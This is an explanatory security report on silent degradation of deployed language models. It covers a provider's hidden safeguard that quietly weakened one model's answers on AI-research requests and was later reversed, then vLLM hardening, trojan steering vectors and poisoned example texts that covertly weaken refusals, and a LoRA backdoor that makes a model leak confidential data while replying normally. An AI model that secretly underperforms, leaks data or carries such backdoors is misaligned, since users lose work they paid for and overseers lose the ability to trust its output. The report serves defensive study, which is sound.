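|---|---|---|
| Detector | It looked for requests aimed at frontier LLM development, with three examples. | How it worked, how often it erred, and whether it judged single requests or whole accounts |
| Intervention | It limited effectiveness, by methods such as the three named. | The method used, its strength, and how much worse the answers became |
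| Reach | An estimated 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations | How many requests it affected before Anthropic replaced it |
| Side effects | Anthropic expected them to be minimal. | Measurements of answer quality on other work |

When so few requests deserve a flag, even a very accurate detector can be wrong about a large share of the requests it flags. If the detector wrongly flagged one harmless request in 10,000, those mistakes alone would make up 0.01% of traffic, a third of Anthropic's estimate. Anthropic later claimed that hidden safeguards had allowed "very few false positives", but gave no rate.

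Some news reports described a different mechanism. Fortune's *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that flagged requests would default to a less capable model. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* also described quiet rerouting, and claimed that Anthropic had left the restriction out of the model's documentation. The original passage contradicts both reports. In it, Anthropic disclosed the restriction and stated that Fable 5 "will not fall back to a different model". An investigator who checked only whether the model had been replaced would therefore have missed the degradation.

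### The prototypes that broke the model's reasoning

Section 7.6 of the revised card includes a short account of how Anthropic developed the safeguard. The section is part of an assessment of model welfare, which covers whether Claude might have experiences that matter morally.

Early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in deployed copies of Mythos 5, and the model showed what Anthropic calls "apparent distress". Anthropic compared the behaviour to "answer thrashing", a problem it had documented in an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. It then tracked distress through outward signs and through probes, which are small classifiers that detect a property from a model's activations. By these measures, the model showed no more apparent distress with the launched version than without the safeguard.

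Anthropic had full access to the model, yet its first attempts to weaken the answers still caused obvious trouble in the model's reasoning. An outsider with less opportunity to test would probably find it harder to degrade a model without obvious signs. This fits the evidence from open models that strong steering is hard to hide, although Anthropic's prototypes may have used a method other than steering. Anthropic did eventually produce a version it was willing to launch.

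The reassuring result is also limited to distress, and a model can reason badly without showing any. In this account, Anthropic gave no figures for reasoning failures in either the prototypes or the launched version.

Anthropic also gave Claude models internal documents about the safeguards and interviewed them. Mythos 5 raised several concerns, and Anthropic believes it had resolved the central ones by launch. In later interviews, Mythos 5 preferred the visible replacement but still expressed some concerns. These answers are hard to interpret, and Mythos 5 repeatedly asked Anthropic to check its self-reports against evidence of its internal states.

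### Why Anthropic wanted the safeguard, and why it hid it

In the original passage, Anthropic worried about speeding up AI development in general, and especially about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own without comparable safeguards. It said it was uncertain how severe these risks were. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but terms mainly restrain customers who intend to obey them. Anthropic argued that a technical barrier would also restrain "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

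After the backlash, a spokesperson also gave Quiroz-Gutierrez a national-security reason. The United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and Anthropic did not want Claude to help adversaries optimise their chips. The original passage mentions chip design but not foreign adversaries.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes at length a statement to developers in which Anthropic explained why it hid the safeguard. Anthropic said that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. It could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly and launch the model sooner.

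To probe a classifier, an attacker rewrites a forbidden request many times, sees which versions the classifier flags, and builds on the ones that get through. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* cites boundary-point jailbreaking, a method of this kind that the UK AI Security Institute has used against Anthropic's classifiers. A visible notice shows the attacker whether the classifier flagged each attempt. If the model instead answers a little worse, the attacker has to judge the quality of each answer, which is slower and less certain.

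A developer that shows notices may therefore need a wider filter that also catches harmless requests close to the forbidden ones. Avoiding that seems to me a real advantage of secrecy, and Anthropic warned Goldman to expect more false positives while it refined the visible version.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* asks, however, why Anthropic did not also use silent safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, where misuse seems more dangerous, if they resist jailbreaks better. Anthropic does not explain this in its statement.

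Readers of the essay also disagreed about whom the secrecy would fool. One predicted that a Chinese laboratory would need only a few hours to learn to recognise degraded answers, while ordinary users would lack the resources to do so. If so, the safeguard would have been least effective against the people Anthropic most wanted to stop. Another reader doubted the prediction, because a laboratory that had never seen the model's full ability in AI research would have nothing to compare the answers with. Neither had tested the idea.

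### What the critics objected to

Some critics objected to the restriction itself, and their objections apply just as much to a visible block. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. He thought the frontier would advance anyway and the imbalance of power would grow. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, warned that the policy would delay the AI side of research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect complained in The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic seemed to trust nobody else to do AI research.

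The concealment drew separate complaints. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned". He also asked why Anthropic had not built another classifier with a notice, as it had for biology and cybersecurity. The different treatment suggested to him that Anthropic was protecting its market position in the name of safety.

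Hiding the safeguard also removed a way to correct it. When Anthropic's earlier filters blocked harmless requests, users could see this and complain, which helped the company make the filters more precise. Users couldn't report the hidden safeguard's false positives because they didn't know about them. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* adds that Anthropic could have widened a hidden safeguard over time without outsiders knowing. They might have noticed the model getting worse without being able to tell why.

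The safeguard also made many more people suspicious than it affected. AI safety research often involves training and modifying language models, so it can look much like frontier development. The essay describes safety researchers who could not tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard, so they were reluctant to use Fable 5 at all. On Anthropic's estimate, nearly all bad answers would still have been ordinary mistakes, but an engineer who got a bad answer about training code could not tell whether it was deliberate.

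Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports a related worry that an academic benchmarking Fable 5 on machine-learning tasks might have measured the weakened model and published its score as the normal model's.

Several critics called the policy "sabotage", which suggests more than the evidence supports. Anthropic described the safeguard as limiting the model's effectiveness, and nobody has shown that it put errors into anyone's work. A less effective model might offer a weaker plan or introduce a subtle bug, and these have very different consequences for the user. Because Anthropic did not explain how the answers would get worse, users could not rule out subtle bugs.

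### The reversal

Late on Wednesday 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. The company apologised and told reporters, "We made the wrong tradeoff." In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 would answer flagged requests and the user would see a notice. Programs that sent requests to the model through the API would receive a reason for the refusal.

Anthropic promised the change for "this week", so the hidden version may have kept running briefly after the announcement. On 11 June it published the revised system card, which replaced the description of the safeguard and deleted a footnote about the alignment properties of models running under the earlier version. The card's changelog lists both edits but does not include the old text.

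The reversal settled the dispute over notifying users, but not the one over access. Lambert praised the quick change but wrote that it did not fully repair the broken trust. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

A commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* had asked Fable 5 to check possibly incorrect mathematics in a published machine-learning paper and try to fix it. The system switched to Opus 4.8, and the work was good enough that the commenter would not have known about the switch without the notice.

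### How the safeguard stands now

Anthropic still restricts this work but now discloses the restriction in its documentation. In November 2026, its developer page *Refusals and fallback* listed "frontier_llm" as a category of refusal. Developers can ask the API to retry a refused request on another model, and the response identifies the model that answered. Anthropic acknowledges that harmless machine-learning work can trigger this category.

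Anthropic charges for these refusals even when the model has produced no output. The charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and it applies only in categories where Anthropic has measured few false positives. It partly addresses the probing problem that led Anthropic to hide the original safeguard. Attackers can still learn from every notice, but they now have to pay for each one, as do researchers whose harmless requests set off the classifier.

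Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, has no separate section on the safeguard. A footnote to one of its behavioural tests shows that blocked requests related to AI research fell back to Claude Opus 5, a newer model than the one Anthropic chose in June. Neither document mentions a return to hidden degradation, but both describe Anthropic's stated policy, and outsiders have few ways to confirm what a provider actually runs.

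### Whether "misuse" is the right word

Anthropic trained Fable 5, offered it to the public and had the authority to change how it behaved. Nobody broke into a server or exceeded their access. Critics knew about the safeguard because Anthropic published the policy on launch day, including its purpose, example methods and an estimate of its reach. An operator who wanted to cheat customers would be unlikely to disclose the plan publicly.

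Page 13 of the card disclosed that some answers would be worse, but even a user who had read it could not tell whether a particular reply came from the weakened model. The launch post would have misled a customer who read nothing else, because it listed the visible safeguards, promised a notice whenever they applied, and left out the hidden one.

The terms of service are a weaker defence than they first appear. A company can reasonably refuse to serve a customer who breaks its terms, but a breach does not obviously justify deliberately supplying worse work as though it were the normal product. The detector would also have made mistakes, so some of the people it affected would have broken no rule and would have had no decision to appeal against.

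The terms are also very broad. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* quotes the consumer version, which prohibits using Claude to develop competing products, including to train "any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". The essay argues that Anthropic could apply this clause to almost any AI research. If so, breaching it is weak evidence that someone was building a dangerous rival to Claude.

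"Misuse" usually suggests that someone lacked permission or meant harm, and the public record doesn't show that either was true of Anthropic. "Silent degradation" describes the policy more accurately. The strongest criticism is of the concealment, since Anthropic could have enforced the same terms with a visible refusal, as it does now. Secrecy allowed a faster launch and a narrower filter, but users flagged by mistake would have paid full price for worse answers without knowing they had reason to complain.

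## Who can change a deployed model's activations, and how to restrict them

Anthropic could weaken Fable 5's answers because it controlled how the model was served. Anyone else would first need some of that control. Protecting a deployment therefore starts with finding out who can alter what the model computes, including suppliers, staff and the company that owns the hardware.

### Why a text-only user cannot set activations

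People who type into a chat window can only choose words, which select rows of the model's embedding table. If the table has 100,000 rows, there are 10^25 possible five-token messages, but each is a sequence of existing rows. A user can't supply a vector that lies between two rows, or add one to the activations at layer 15.

Text influences activations, as jailbreaks show, and someone might find wording that has much the same effect as a steering vector. The damage normally stays within that person's own conversation, but it spreads if the application passes the text to other people's assistants, for instance in a shared document.

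The assistant's tools can also let users get around the restriction to text. vLLM offers a demonstration tool that runs model-written code in a container, a partly isolated environment on the server. vLLM's *Security* page warns that this container has no network isolation by default and may be able to reach internal services. A user who gets the model to write hostile code might be able to contact the inference server from inside the operator's network. An operator who needs such a tool should block its access to that network.

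### What each actor can alter

| Actor | What the actor can alter | Harm that could follow | Whom it affects | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User with a text-only interface | The words of their own request | Poor answers or refusals, through wording alone | The user | The text in the request log |
| User allowed to send prompt embeddings | The input vectors of their own request | Any of the three harms, or a server crash if the input code has a flaw | The user, or everyone on the server after a crash | The vectors, if the server stores them |
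| Supplier of vectors or adapters | The contents of a file that the operator loads | Any of the three, perhaps only on one topic | Everyone whose requests use the file | The file |
| Employee with server access | Loaded files, plugins, steering settings and sometimes weights | Any of the three | All users or selected ones | Change records and logs, unless the employee can edit them |
| Host | Anything in the machine's memory or on its disks | Any of the three | Everyone the machine serves | None that the operator can rely on |
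| Operator | Instructions, vectors, adapters and the choice of model | Any of the three | Its own users | Internal records, which users can't see |
| Developer | The weights, and everything else if it also serves the model | Any of the three | Everyone who uses the model | A changed weight file, if the developer changed the weights |

The three harms are false refusals, disengagement and silent degradation. The table shows what each kind of access would allow, which goes beyond what anyone has demonstrated, especially for disengagement.

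Users who send embeddings normally affect only themselves, but some services place a proxy between users and the model. NVIDIA describes a "transform proxy" for its NIM software that receives ordinary text, converts it to embeddings and forwards them to the server. Whoever controls that proxy chooses the input vectors for every user behind it. Operators should protect the proxy as carefully as the inference server.

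Suppliers of steering data can affect many users without access to the server. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* describes an attack on the example texts that people share for computing steering vectors. Replacing 4 to 6% of the tokens in these texts was enough to produce a vector that still had its advertised effect on harmless prompts but also covertly weakened the model's refusals. The attack was designed for jailbreaking, but the same method might also push a vector towards refusal.

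Adapters can hide more selective behaviour. Red Hat's *LoRA backdoor threat* (2026) reproduces an attack by the security group originsec on a model with half a billion parameters. Training on 270 examples took about six minutes on one consumer graphics card and produced a 35 MB adapter. 130 examples taught the model to email confidential drug data to an outsider while replying normally, and the other 140 taught it to behave well otherwise. In a test of four prompts, the model leaked the data on both confidential ones and behaved properly on the other two. Four prompts on a very small model are weak evidence that the attack is reliable. The attack also stole data rather than degrading answers, but similar training could presumably teach a model to answer carelessly on one subject.

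An adapter can also do the work of a steering vector. For an activation x, a LoRA adapter adds

A(Bᵀx)

to a layer's output, where A and B are its small trained matrices. If Bᵀx comes out nearly the same for every token, the adapter adds nearly the same vector every time. An operator who bans steering but lets customers upload adapters has therefore not closed off steering.

### Turn off embedding input unless someone needs it

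The easiest control is to refuse embedding vectors as input, because most services never use them. vLLM accepts them only if the operator sets the flag `--enable-prompt-embeds`, and NVIDIA's NIM and Dynamo require the same flag. NIM supports embeddings only with its vLLM backend, not with TensorRT-LLM or SGLang. That limit is specific to NIM, so an operator who runs SGLang directly still needs to check its settings.

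According to vLLM's manual, the flag should be enabled only for trusted users because embeddings of the wrong shape may crash the engine. Steering is another reason for this restriction. In the chat interface, a caller can place embeddings in any message, including the system message, which normally carries the operator's instructions. A gateway (a program that receives requests before the inference server does) should therefore write the system message itself and reject embeddings from anyone without an approved use for them.

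If the server stops accepting embeddings as input, some customers lose the caching and privacy that embeddings offer. NVIDIA also lists other uses, including embedding models suited to a particular field and pipelines that pass vectors between stages. The privacy is limited because whoever runs the server has the model's embedding table and can usually turn ordinary embeddings back into words by finding the matching rows.

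If someone does need embeddings, the server should check their shape and size before doing anything else with them. A valid input has one row for each token position and as many columns as the model's activations have numbers. vLLM also caps the memory that one payload may occupy, at 2 GiB by default. For a model with 4,096 numbers per vector, stored at 2 bytes each, one vector takes 8,192 bytes, so the cap allows

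2 GiB / 8,192 bytes = 262,144 vectors

in a single payload. An operator whose customers never send more than 8,192 positions could lower the cap to 64 MiB. The cost is an occasional rejection of a legitimate long prompt.

These checks prevent crashes and memory exhaustion, but they can't detect steering. A malicious soft prompt of 20 vectors has the same shape as the embeddings of a harmless 20-token sentence, so only inspecting the values could distinguish them.

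### The 2025 vulnerability in vLLM's embedding input

On 20 November 2025 the vLLM project disclosed CVE-2025-62164, a serious flaw in how it handled prompt embeddings. The flaw affected versions from 0.10.2 up to, but not including, 0.11.1. *vLLM deserialization vulnerability leading to DoS and potential RCE* (2025), a copy of the project's advisory kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, credits the discovery to Omri Fainaro and Bary Levy of the AXION Security Research Team.

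The cause was how vLLM handled a compact format for tables of numbers. When most of a table is zero, a sender can save space by listing only the nonzero values, their positions, and the table's full size. The server then builds the whole table and writes each value into its place. PyTorch, the library vLLM uses for this, can check that every position lies inside the table, but the check is off by default, and vLLM didn't turn it on. A false position could therefore make the server write outside the table, into memory that held other data.

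Exploiting the flaw would probably crash the server, cutting off everyone using it. The advisory says an attacker might also be able to run their own code, but it does not demonstrate this. A crash does not steer the model, and causing one requires no knowledge of activations. Running code on the server would be more serious for steering, because it could give the attacker much of an employee's access.

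GitLab's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025) rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10 and assumes the attacker has an ordinary account. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164* describes the same route as open without credentials. Both can be right, depending on whether the operator has set an API key, the password that programs send with their requests.

The first fix, in version 0.11.1, only turned embedding input off by default. Operators who turned it back on were still vulnerable, according to OSV's *vLLM introduced enhanced protection for CVE-2025-62164* (2026). Version 0.13.0 added the missing check, but two more problems followed in 2026.

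| Disclosed | Flaw | vLLM versions affected | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | The server did not check positions in compact tables (CVE-2025-62164). | 0.10.2 to before 0.11.1 | 0.11.1 turned the feature off by default. |
| January 2026 | The same flaw remained wherever an operator had enabled the feature. | 0.10.2 to before 0.13.0 | 0.13.0 added the check. |
| July 2026 | A request made only of embeddings crashed models that use M-RoPE, a way of encoding positions (CVE-2026-55514). | 0.12.0 to before 0.24.0 | 0.24.0 |
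| August 2026 | Simultaneous requests could get past the added check (CVE-2026-73557). | 0.20.2rc0 to before 0.26.0 | 0.26.0 |

NVD's *CVE-2026-73557 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, traces the August problem to a check that depended on a switch shared by the whole server process. One request could turn the switch back off while the server was still loading another request's table. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55514* (2026) notes that anyone with permission to use the completions endpoint could trigger the July crash.

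An operator who needs embedding input should therefore run version 0.26.0 or later. Operators whose users send only text have good reason to leave the feature off, because each of the repaired flaws was in code they don't need to expose.

### Keep customers apart

Giving each customer a separate server is safest, but it wastes expensive hardware whenever a customer is idle. Most services instead share servers among customers and process tokens from many requests in one batch. Steering code must then track which request each token belongs to, because a mistake could steer another customer's answer. *vLLM-Lens*, which describes the plugin of that name, calls this a core challenge and explains how the plugin steers only the tokens of requests that specify steering.

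Shared caches also connect different users' requests. When two requests begin with the same text, vLLM can reuse the computation it stored for the first. The second response then starts sooner, so an attacker can test guesses about other people's prompts by timing responses. The vLLM project cites research in which timing identified a match almost perfectly from a prefix of eight tokens.

Such a cache might also carry steering from one user's request to another's. If a plugin steers one request and the server indexes the stored results only by the request's text, a later request that starts with the same text would reuse the steered results. An operator who runs a steering plugin should test for this.

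vLLM's remedy is a "cache salt", a secret value attached to each request. Only requests with the same salt can share stored text, so giving each customer a different salt keeps them apart. The cost is repeated work. If 50 customers use the same 2,000-token instructions, a shared cache processes 2,000 tokens once, while separate salts require 100,000.

Callers can attach an identifier to an image, audio or video file, and vLLM uses it to find the stored version. If two callers use the same identifier for different files, vLLM silently discards the later file and answers from the earlier one. This also applies to images supplied as embeddings. A user who can guess someone else's identifier could therefore change that person's answer without any access to the server. vLLM recommends long random identifiers, with a salt as additional protection. The salt separates only the cache for shared prompt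 beginnings, so the identifiers still have to be hard to guess.

### Keep steering hooks out of production

A hook is code that runs at a chosen point in the model's computation and can read or change the activations there. *vLLM Hook v0* (Ko and Chen, 2026) presents the lack of built-in steering in vLLM as a gap. For a service that never steers, this lack is a safety feature, and the operator should avoid adding steering support by accident.

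vLLM's "general plugins" load in every vLLM process and can override parts of the engine (vLLM, 2025). By default, vLLM loads every general plugin it finds on the machine. The *vLLM-lens* package registers itself as a general plugin when installed and accepts steering vectors in individual requests, according to its PyPI page. A researcher who installs it on a production server may therefore let any customer steer their own answers, if the gateway passes the extra fields through. Anyone who can rewrite requests between the customers and the server could steer other people's answers.

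Large models offer no protection. The developers of vLLM-Lens ran it on Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters.

The following vLLM settings deserve a check before launch.

| Setting | Default | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| `VLLM_PLUGINS` | Not set, so every installed general plugin loads | A steering plugin can start without anyone choosing it. |
| `VLLM_ALLOW_RUNTIME_LORA_UPDATING`, with `--enable-lora` | Off | Callers can load and remove adapters while the server runs. |
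| `VLLM_SERVER_DEV_MODE` | Off | Callers can run internal engine commands. |
| `--grpc-port` | Off | It opens a second entrance with no authentication or encryption. |
| `--api-key` | Not set | Even with a key, some control functions stay open to callers without one. |

The last row is easy to overlook. An API key protects the usual addresses for chat and text completion, but vLLM leaves others open, including ones that pause the server, update the model's weights, or give access to the model itself. The security tracker of NixOS, a Linux distribution, also lists a flaw that let callers bypass the key in vLLM versions from 0.3.0 until 0.22.0.

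vLLM recommends a reverse proxy, a gateway that forwards only approved types of request and blocks everything else. A firewall should then prevent anyone from going around it. Red Hat provides a network rule for this purpose, and lists a compromised "sidecar", a helper program that runs beside the server, among the callers it blocks. An operator shouldn't count on that. A helper in the same pod (a group of containers that share a network address) can reach the server without crossing the network boundary that the rule controls.

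Where an operator has enabled adapter loading, a customer can use the same key to chat and to load an adapter. In Red Hat's test, however, vLLM listed the adapter as a separate model, and only requests that named it got the altered behaviour. To harm other customers, an attacker would also have to redirect their requests or replace an adapter those customers already use. Red Hat advises operators who need adapters to load approved ones when the server starts, so that adding or changing one requires a restart.

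Removing hooks has a bigger downside if the operator wants to monitor activations, since vLLM-Lens and IBM's *vLLM.hook* both combine reading with steering. The operator could instead build a version of the plugin without the steering code, or replay a sample of requests on a separate, locked-down server. Replaying requests takes extra hardware and would miss steering that happens only on the production machine.

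### Pin and sign every file the server loads

Services that steer on purpose or use adapters have to control which files the server accepts. They can pin each file by recording its digest, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, and refusing any file with a different digest. Changing a single number in a steering vector changes the digest. A label such as "latest" doesn't protect against changes, because the supplier can move it to a new file at any time. Red Hat recommends pinning adapters by digest and keeping them in a private store, so that a change on a public site can't reach production automatically.

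A digital signature also proves that a particular person or system approved the file. Neither a signature nor a digest shows that the contents are harmless, since an operator can pin and sign a poisoned vector.

The signed package should also include the steering settings, which are the strength λ, the layer, the token positions and any condition for applying the vector. In the formula h' = h + λv, raising λ from 1 to 10 drastically changes the model's behaviour and a negative λ reverses the vector's effect, but neither changes the digest of the vector file. Signing the package gives little protection if a request can supply its own vector and settings, as vLLM-Lens permits.

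Plugins and vLLM's caches need the same treatment. vLLM loads files from its cache directories without checking their integrity, and some of the formats can run code. Only the account that runs the server should be able to write to those directories.

Pinning and signing use almost no computing power, but they do take staff time, because every update needs a new digest and signature, and someone has to protect the signing keys.

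### Require a second person to approve changes

An employee who can both prepare and install a steering file could, acting alone, degrade the service deliberately or by mistake. Requiring a colleague's approval makes both less likely. The server should enforce this rule by accepting only steering files that both people have signed. The rule provides no protection if the two employees share an administrator account, because either could approve their own work.

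The second person can check where a vector came from, what data went into it, which model it was made for and how that model performed in tests with the proposed settings, but they can't judge the vector by reading its numbers. Red Hat recommends keeping a record of this kind of information for adapters and testing them with adversarial prompts as well as the intended task. For steering, the tests should include harmless requests and complete written answers, since multiple-choice scores can miss the damage.

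Approval rules should cover the server's settings too. Red Hat's tools can scan a group of servers for the setting that allows adapter loading and either report it or block it. Red Hat is promoting its own products, but other tools can make the same check. Anyone who can change the scanning policy can switch off the protection, so policy changes also need a second signature.

The main drawback of requiring approval is delay, since operators value steering as a fast way to repair a live model. One compromise is to let one engineer remove a vector in an emergency but require two to approve any addition. Vectors that serve as safeguards need an exception, since removing one could make the model easier to misuse.

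Requiring two signatures for a change restrains individuals but not the company. Anthropic's hidden safeguard, for example, would probably have met any such requirement, because Anthropic itself had decided to use it.

### Log each intervention with the requests it touched

Ordinary logs can miss a change made while the server is running. Red Hat describes an attacker who loads an adapter, uses it and removes it with three requests. The server writes no file, and its log shows little more than successful requests. If the adapter were loaded for ten seconds, checking the list of loaded models once a minute would catch it only about one time in six. Steering through vLLM-Lens would not appear in that list, because the vector arrives inside the request.

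An operator needs a record of every change, including who made it, who approved it, the file's digest and the settings used. The operator should also log each steered request. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day at a steady rate, and someone installs a conditional vector for eight hours that affects 0.03% of requests. The vector would change about 1,000 of the 3.3 million requests that arrive in that time. If the operator had logged only the installation, an investigator would have to treat all 3.3 million as possibly affected. With an entry for each steered request, the operator can find the 1,000 and warn those users or redo their work.

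Each log entry needs only a request number, the time, the server, the digest, the layer and the strength actually applied. At 200 bytes per entry, steering all 10 million daily requests would produce 2 GB of logs a day. Privacy is a greater concern than storage, since a list of requests that triggered a condition may reveal what people asked about. The operator can leave the text out of the log and limit who can read the log and how long it is kept.

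The inference server should immediately send its log entries to a separate system that its administrators can't edit. The gateway should keep its own record of requests, including any extra fields, so that investigators can compare the two. A dishonest employee would then have to alter both records to hide a change. A host or operator could still deliberately leave entries out, and users who suspect that need ways to check the service from outside.

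## Checking steering vectors and soft prompts before loading them

A signature shows who approved a steering file, but not what the file will do to the model, so an operator needs to find that out before loading someone else's file. The label is unreliable, because a vector labeled "reply in Spanish" can also change which requests the model refuses.

### How a vector can do more than its label promises

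In the earlier two-dimensional example, the model refused any request whose first coordinate was at least 2. Let the second coordinate measure how much of the reply is in Spanish. A vector that only adds Spanish might be (0, 2), but suppose the supplier provides v = (−1.5, 2) instead.

With λ = 1, the harmless soup request moves from (1.2, 0.9) to (−0.3, 2.9), and the model answers in Spanish as promised. A typical harmful request moves from (3, 1) to (1.5, 3), which is below the threshold, so the model answers it too. An operator who tested the vector only on harmless requests would find nothing wrong.

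The hidden part can be large and still leave most of the advertised effect intact. This vector has length 2.5 and a cosine of −0.6 with the refusal direction, but the part that produces Spanish has length 2, or 80% of the vector's length. In real models, the direction for an ordinary property need not be at right angles to the refusal direction. Some overlap arises by accident. For example, a vector that Li and colleagues built for another purpose increased false refusals.

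People already share such files. Hugging Face hosts ready-made steering vectors for Llama 3, Mistral Large and other open models. Some people share only the pairs of example texts used to compute a vector, known as a contrastive dataset. This sharing is still much less common than the sharing of whole models.

### The trojan activation attack

*Trojan Activation Attack* (Wang and Shu, 2024; first released in 2023) is an early account of attacks that use steering vectors. The attacker adds malicious vectors to an open model, then either runs it as a web service or republishes it. The vectors act on every request, and users see no altered prompt because the attacker changes only the activations.

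Wang and Shu tried this on Llama 2 and Vicuna, two families of open chat models. These are their results for the 7-billion-parameter versions, using free-form prompts:

| Measure | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after | Vicuna, before | Vicuna, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers both truthful and informative | 65.5% | 55.3% | 29.4% | 25.2% |
| Harmful requests refused | 75.6% | 48.3% | 81.9% | 1.7% |

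The first row matters more for silent degradation, though most later work followed up the second. Wang and Shu searched for a steering strength that lowered truthfulness while keeping the text fluent, which is what someone quietly degrading an assistant would want. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 that invite common misconceptions, so Llama 2 gave about 83 fewer good answers. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 had a similar drop of 10 to 12 percentage points, depending on the prompt format.

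One proposed defence is a checker that confirms a model has no additional files. This would catch a vector secretly added alongside the weights, but it would not help an operator who trusts a vector's label and loads it on purpose.

### Poisoned example texts

*Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, June 2026) demonstrates an attack on an operator who loads a steering vector supplied by someone else. The attacker provides a bundle containing the example texts, the finished vector, a recommended strength and a certificate. The operator recomputes the vector from the texts, reads the texts, and tries the vector on harmless prompts, but a poisoned bundle can pass all three checks.

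They tested two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each model, they made vectors for four properties (replying in Spanish, in French, in lowercase, or with bold text), giving eight combinations of model and property. Each vector came from 20 pairs of texts. The attack changed about 120 tokens per combination, roughly 4 to 6% of those it could edit, and did not change the instruction that named the property. Most edits were near-synonyms, such as "concise" for "short" or "poetry" for "poem".

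With the poisoned vectors, the models complied with 20 to 55% of harmful requests. With clean vectors at the same strength, compliance stayed below 11% in seven of the eight combinations. The exception was Gemma's lowercase vector, which reached 25% even when clean. An operator would have had reason to reject that vector anyway, because it produced lowercase replies to only 14% of harmless prompts.

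The advertised effect survived. On harmless prompts, the share of replies with the promised property never moved by more than 11 percentage points, and the two largest changes were increases. The poisoned vectors were also about as long as the clean ones in seven combinations, so a check on length would have found little. Llama's lowercase vector showed the largest effect:

| Vector | Cosine with the refusal direction | Harmful requests answered | Harmless replies in lowercase |
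|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | −0.01 | 4% | 83% |
| Poisoned | −0.48 | 55% | 91% |

The certificate doesn't help because it proves only that running these texts through this model produces this vector. The poisoned bundle passes that check because the problem is in the texts. An operator who ignores the supplier's vector and computes a new one from the same texts gets the same harmful result.

Reading the texts doesn't help much either. Aidakhmetov and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to flag any text that looked harmful or tampered with. It flagged none of the 320 clean texts and 17 of the 960 poisoned ones, or 1.8%. Eleven of the 17 were versions of one original text about explaining a refrigerator to a ten-year-old, and the edits had replaced the refrigerator with things such as a bartender.

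The 1.8% figure slightly understates the audit's value to defenders. The 960 texts made up 24 datasets, and one flag is enough reason to reject a whole dataset, so the audit might have stopped several. But an attacker can run the same audit first and replace whatever it flags.

### Whether poisoning could cause false refusals

All of these payloads weakened refusal. Nobody appears to have tested the opposite attack, a poisoned dataset whose vector makes a model refuse harmless requests. Aidakhmetov and colleagues list other attack objectives as unexplored.

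If small edits can turn a steering vector away from the refusal direction, similar edits can probably turn one towards it. Vectors that point towards it cause false refusals, a problem that *AlphaSteer* (2025) tries to avoid by steering more selectively.

Wang and Shu also report a result that hints that an attack can increase refusals by accident. Their table shows Llama 2's refusals of ordinary Wikipedia-style prompts rising from 9% to 15% under attack with one prompt format. But their text says refusals fell in that condition, so either the table or the text is wrong, and the result is weak evidence.

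The opposite attack, which makes the model refuse harmless requests, should be harder to hide. If an attacker replaces the example vector with (1.5, 2), the soup request moves to (2.7, 2.9), where the model refuses it. The operator would notice this in the first trial on harmless prompts. That trial wouldn't reveal weakened refusal, because the model was going to answer those prompts anyway.

An attacker could respond by keeping the component small, since weak steering affects only requests near the boundary. With (0.5, 2), the model still answers the soup request, which reaches only 1.7, but not a harmless request that rises from 1.6 to 2.1. Test prompts should therefore include many harmless requests that sound risky, such as questions about drug doses, network security or knives.

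### Inspecting a vector

An operator can check a steering vector by recomputing it, which requires the example texts, the exact model, the layer, the token position and the prompt format. If the result differs from the supplied vector, either the settings are wrong or the vector came from something else. A match shows only that the supplier calculated the vector as described.

It is often simpler for an operator to write the text pairs than to rely on a supplier, since twenty pairs were enough for these vectors. Writing them in-house removes the risk of poisoned texts, but not the risk of accidental overlap.

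**Measure its cosine with the refusal direction.** The operator first computes the refusal direction on the same model and at the layer where the vector will act. Aidakhmetov and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. After scaling that direction to length 1 and calling it r,

cosine = (v·r) / length of v

A negative value means the vector pushes away from refusal, and a positive value means it pushes towards it. The clean vectors in the study were all within 0.10 of zero, while the poisoned ones averaged between −0.22 and −0.59. For comparison, two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016.

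Their proposed screen rejects only vectors that point away from refusal, because they were worried about jailbreaks. An operator worried about false refusals should limit the vector's cosine with the refusal direction on both the positive and negative sides. The right limit depends on the property the vector is meant to steer. A vector for bold text has no obvious reason to score −0.4, and I would discard one that did and distrust its supplier. A vector for caution or politeness might overlap with refusal for harmless reasons.

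An attacker who knows about the screen can try to stay under its limit. Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested this on Llama's lowercase vector. Limiting the attack to 0.10 cut harmful compliance from 55% to 5.7%, barely above the clean vector's 4.3%. With a limit of 0.30, compliance reached only 8.3%. These results are encouraging, but they cover one property on one model.

**Remove the refusal component.** If the vector is worth keeping, the operator can subtract the part that lies along r:

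v' = v − (v·r)r

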